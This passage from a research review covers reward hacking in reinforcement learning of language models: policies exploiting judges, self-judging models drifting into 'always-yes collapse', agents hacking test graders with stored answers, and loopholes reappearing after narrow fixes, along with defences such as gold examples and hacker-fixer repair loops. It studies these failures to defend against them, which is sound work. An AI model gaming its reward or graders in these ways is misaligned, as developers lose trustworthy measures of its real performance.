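Correcting only the average error can be harmful. Reddy M and Karmakar converted the judge's scores into expected test results with a rule that kept the scores in the same order, so it couldn't change which program scored highest. The conversion reduced the average error by about 30%. But because the judge usually scored code too low, the conversion raised most scores, including those of bad programs the judge had already overrated. On a set of the judge's worst overestimates, the average overestimate grew from 0.52 to 0.76.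 In a ladder that accepts everything above a fixed score, the same correction could let more wrong patches through.

### Labels from majority answers

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) updates a verifier without trusted labels. A single model solves mathematics problems and checks its own solutions. It makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer. The problem stays in the training batch only if the model accepts more than half of them.

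Suppose the model attempts a problem 32 times and answers 12 in 20 attempts, 15 in eight and 20 in four. If the problem stays in the batch, training rewards the model for giving the most common answer, 12, for judging solutions that reach 12 as correct, and for judging a solution that reaches 20 as incorrect. The model also trains on correcting solutions that the verifier rejects. All of this happens on every batch, so the verifier changes as often as the policy does.

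If the right answer is 15, only the filter can catch the mistake. A mistake that gets through trains the solver to repeat it and the verifier to approve it. The verifier never trains on a majority answer labelled wrong, because the method either drops the problem or treats the majority answer as correct. It can get better at catching wrong majority answers only if what it learns from other errors also applies to them.

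The experiments suggest that this happened to some extent. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the filter removed about 22% of the wrong majority answers at first and nearly 50% by the end. It discarded about 5% of the correct ones throughout. Its false-positive rate therefore fell from 78% to just over 50%, and its J rose from about 0.17 to nearly 0.45. Reward accuracy stayed above 90%, while under plain majority voting it fell from about 95% to 80%.

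Removing parts of the method helps to locate the gain. The table averages the reported scores on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Training method | First attempt | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| CoVerRL without verifier training | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

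An untrained verifier added almost nothing to majority voting, so updating it was essential here. But training the model to check and correct solutions helped even with the filter off, so cleaner labels explain only part of the improvement. The benchmarks use reference answers that were not used in training. On RewardBench, an outside test of judges, the verifier's score rose for all three models, for example from 58.6 to 70.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. These checks make it unlikely that the solver and the verifier simply learned to agree on the same mistakes.

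Balancing "correct" and "incorrect" examples may have prevented a collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method that did not balance them, the verifier began to reject nearly everything and the policy's final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. That method also used a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

A weak verifier may be better used to weight votes than to filter out answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liao and colleagues in which a verifier with tools had a precision of only 25% to 39%. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding answers based on those verdicts made the results worse.

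### One model as agent and judge

When the policy also acts as the judge, each update can change the judge's standards. Dash and colleagues studied this in Soft-SVeRL, the version of their checklist method in which the model being trained scores its own responses. A more lenient judge raises the average reward just as better responses do.

Suppose the policy meets 70% of the checklist items, and the judge accepts 90% of the items that are met and 30% of those that aren't. The reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the policy improves until it meets 80% of the items, the reward rises to 0.78. It also rises to 0.78 if the responses stay the same and the judge starts accepting half of the unmet items, so optimising the reward doesn't favour the real improvement.

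A policy trained against a fixed outside judge can exploit the judge's flaws, but it can't make the judge more lenient. When one model serves as both policy and judge, it can do both, and the judge may accept the model's typical mistakes from the start. In a run without safeguards, the model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call the endpoint *always-yes collapse* because the judge accepts almost every item.

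They countered it in several ways:

- **Gold examples.** The model practised judging responses whose correct item-by-item verdicts were already known.
- **Replay.** It also practised on its own recent responses. An item became a positive example if at least 75% of the judge's votes were Yes, and a negative one if at most 37.5% were. The method left out anything in between.
- **A penalty on Yes votes.** If a response failed at least one item, training lowered the probability of Yes on every item of that response that had received a Yes vote.

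Of these methods, only the gold examples add information from outside the model. Replay keeps the judge's training data up to date, but a mistake shared by all the votes becomes a label. The penalty can also suppress correct verdicts, since a response that meets nine of ten items should get nine Yes votes. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better than a strong one.

A rule-based program, which never supplied reward in these runs, measured IFEval accuracy.

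| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy itself, unprotected | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy, with gold examples and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| With replay as well | 100 | 76.3% |
| With eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
| A fixed copy of the original policy | 200 | 73.8% |
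| A fixed 20-billion-parameter judge | 200 | 82.4% |

The protected runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the one that collapsed. The safeguards allowed some improvement early in training, but the runs were too short to show whether the safeguards would prevent a collapse by step 400. A separate, stronger judge also did much better than self-judging. On this evidence, self-judging makes sense mainly when a developer has no better judge or can't afford to run one.

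The fixed copy of the original policy brought no gain, but it didn't cause a collapse within 200 steps. Freezing a judge doesn't always make it safe. *Self-certainty* methods reward a model for being confident in its own answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy exploited a frozen scorer of this kind near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted the full 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, self-certainty rewards collapsed.

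*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) separates the two problems in models that generate images and judge the results. Its experiments ran for 2,000 training steps with five random seeds. Freezing the judge stopped training from changing the judge's standards, but the model still exploited it to some extent. This remaining exploitation disappeared as occasional verdicts from outside the model covered more of the outputs. A KL penalty could not eliminate it at any strength.

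### Retraining on successful attacks

A developer can also search for false positives and use them as training examples. These are easy to label. For example, a response that contains only a colon obviously doesn't solve the problem.

Li and colleagues used this approach to repair their yes/no judge, which had led to collapse in five of ten runs on MATH. They searched for short pieces of text that changed the judge's verdict from no to yes, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the mean number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42 over ten seeds, and the median fell from 168 to 40. The mean fell further because a few runs with very many false positives had inflated it. The retrained judge prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

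The repaired judge still had flaws. When the researchers repeated their search, they found new pieces of text that it accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation below an exposure of 1.9 rewarded exploits per step. With 256 responses per step and a 31% chance of acceptance, a pattern would have to appear in about 2.4% of responses to reach that level. This is only a rough guide, since the judges and policies were different, but it suggests why a policy may not exploit a judge's known flaws during a training run, though a longer run or another policy could.

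Li and colleagues used the same pairing of policy and judge in all their training runs. Evidence for other defences is also limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Repairing the environment

For an agent that edits files and runs programs, the flaw may be in the test scripts or in the boundary between the agent's workspace and the grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop that looks for such flaws and repairs them. The grader first moves to a separate environment, so that an attack has to work through the files the agent submits. The loop then proceeds as follows:

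1. A model acting as the hacker reads the task and the verifier's code, and tries to earn the target reward without doing the work.
2. If it succeeds, a model judge decides whether the attempt was a real exploit or a legitimate solution.
3. For a real exploit, a second model, the fixer, changes the environment or its verifier.
4. The change takes effect only if it passes validation, and the hacker then attacks the new version.

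For the date bug, the hacker might submit a parser that returns stored answers for every date in the tests. The fixer could respond by generating new dates for each rollout. Rajan found that most model-written repair tests rejected the reference patch, so validation matters. Step 2 can also fail, because an exploit that the judge mistakes for honest work never reaches the fixer.

The hacker reads the verifier's code, which the policy in training normally can't do, so it can find flaws that the policy might never reach. It may also miss errors that the policy makes out of habit. If the hacker gives up, the developer learns only that this hacker failed within its budget.

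Repairs of this kind can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan's automatic loop, which ran each proposed repair in a container, fixed nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In Thaman's tests of tool-using agents, protecting the graders better reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of genuine success. Both results come from testing finished models, so they don't show how a policy would respond to the repaired environments during training.

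### Whether closing one loophole opens another

In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit and the policy moved to another. Before each run, they had used exposure to predict the next exploit, and three of the four predictions were right. Choosing the pattern with the judge's highest false-positive rate would have been wrong all four times. A developer who has just closed one loophole should therefore look next at wrong answers that the policy already writes, even if the judge accepts others more often.

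The success of repeated updates depends partly on how quickly they follow changes in the policy. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a search program that detected each refit of the verifier and moved to kinds of programs that had no labels yet. Against a frozen verifier, it found programs whose predicted scores were 0.264 too high. Against the refitted one, the excess was 0.039, and the programs' true scores averaged 0.279 instead of 0.206. Refitting removed most of the false reward, but the verifier was still poor at recognising good programs, since a perfect verifier led to true scores of at least 0.59 under this kind of pressure. Unlike a policy in training, the search program couldn't learn from one task to the next.

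Some repairs fail because they are too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated settings, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and added a new rule whenever a loophole was found. In five settings that ran for 100 rounds, loopholes kept accumulating. Many of the new rules prohibited the visible form of an exploit, so the models used the same method with different wording.

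A repair can also remove the flaw that makes an exploit possible. Helff and colleagues' logic verifier rewarded lists of labels because it checked only the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier designed to close that shortcut kept the training reward close to the true reward. In the date parser example, adding a test for 1900 catches patches that treat 1900 as a leap year, but a policy can pass it by special-casing that year and still get 2100 wrong. Comparing the parser with an independent calendar library on randomly chosen dates from several centuries would catch both mistakes.
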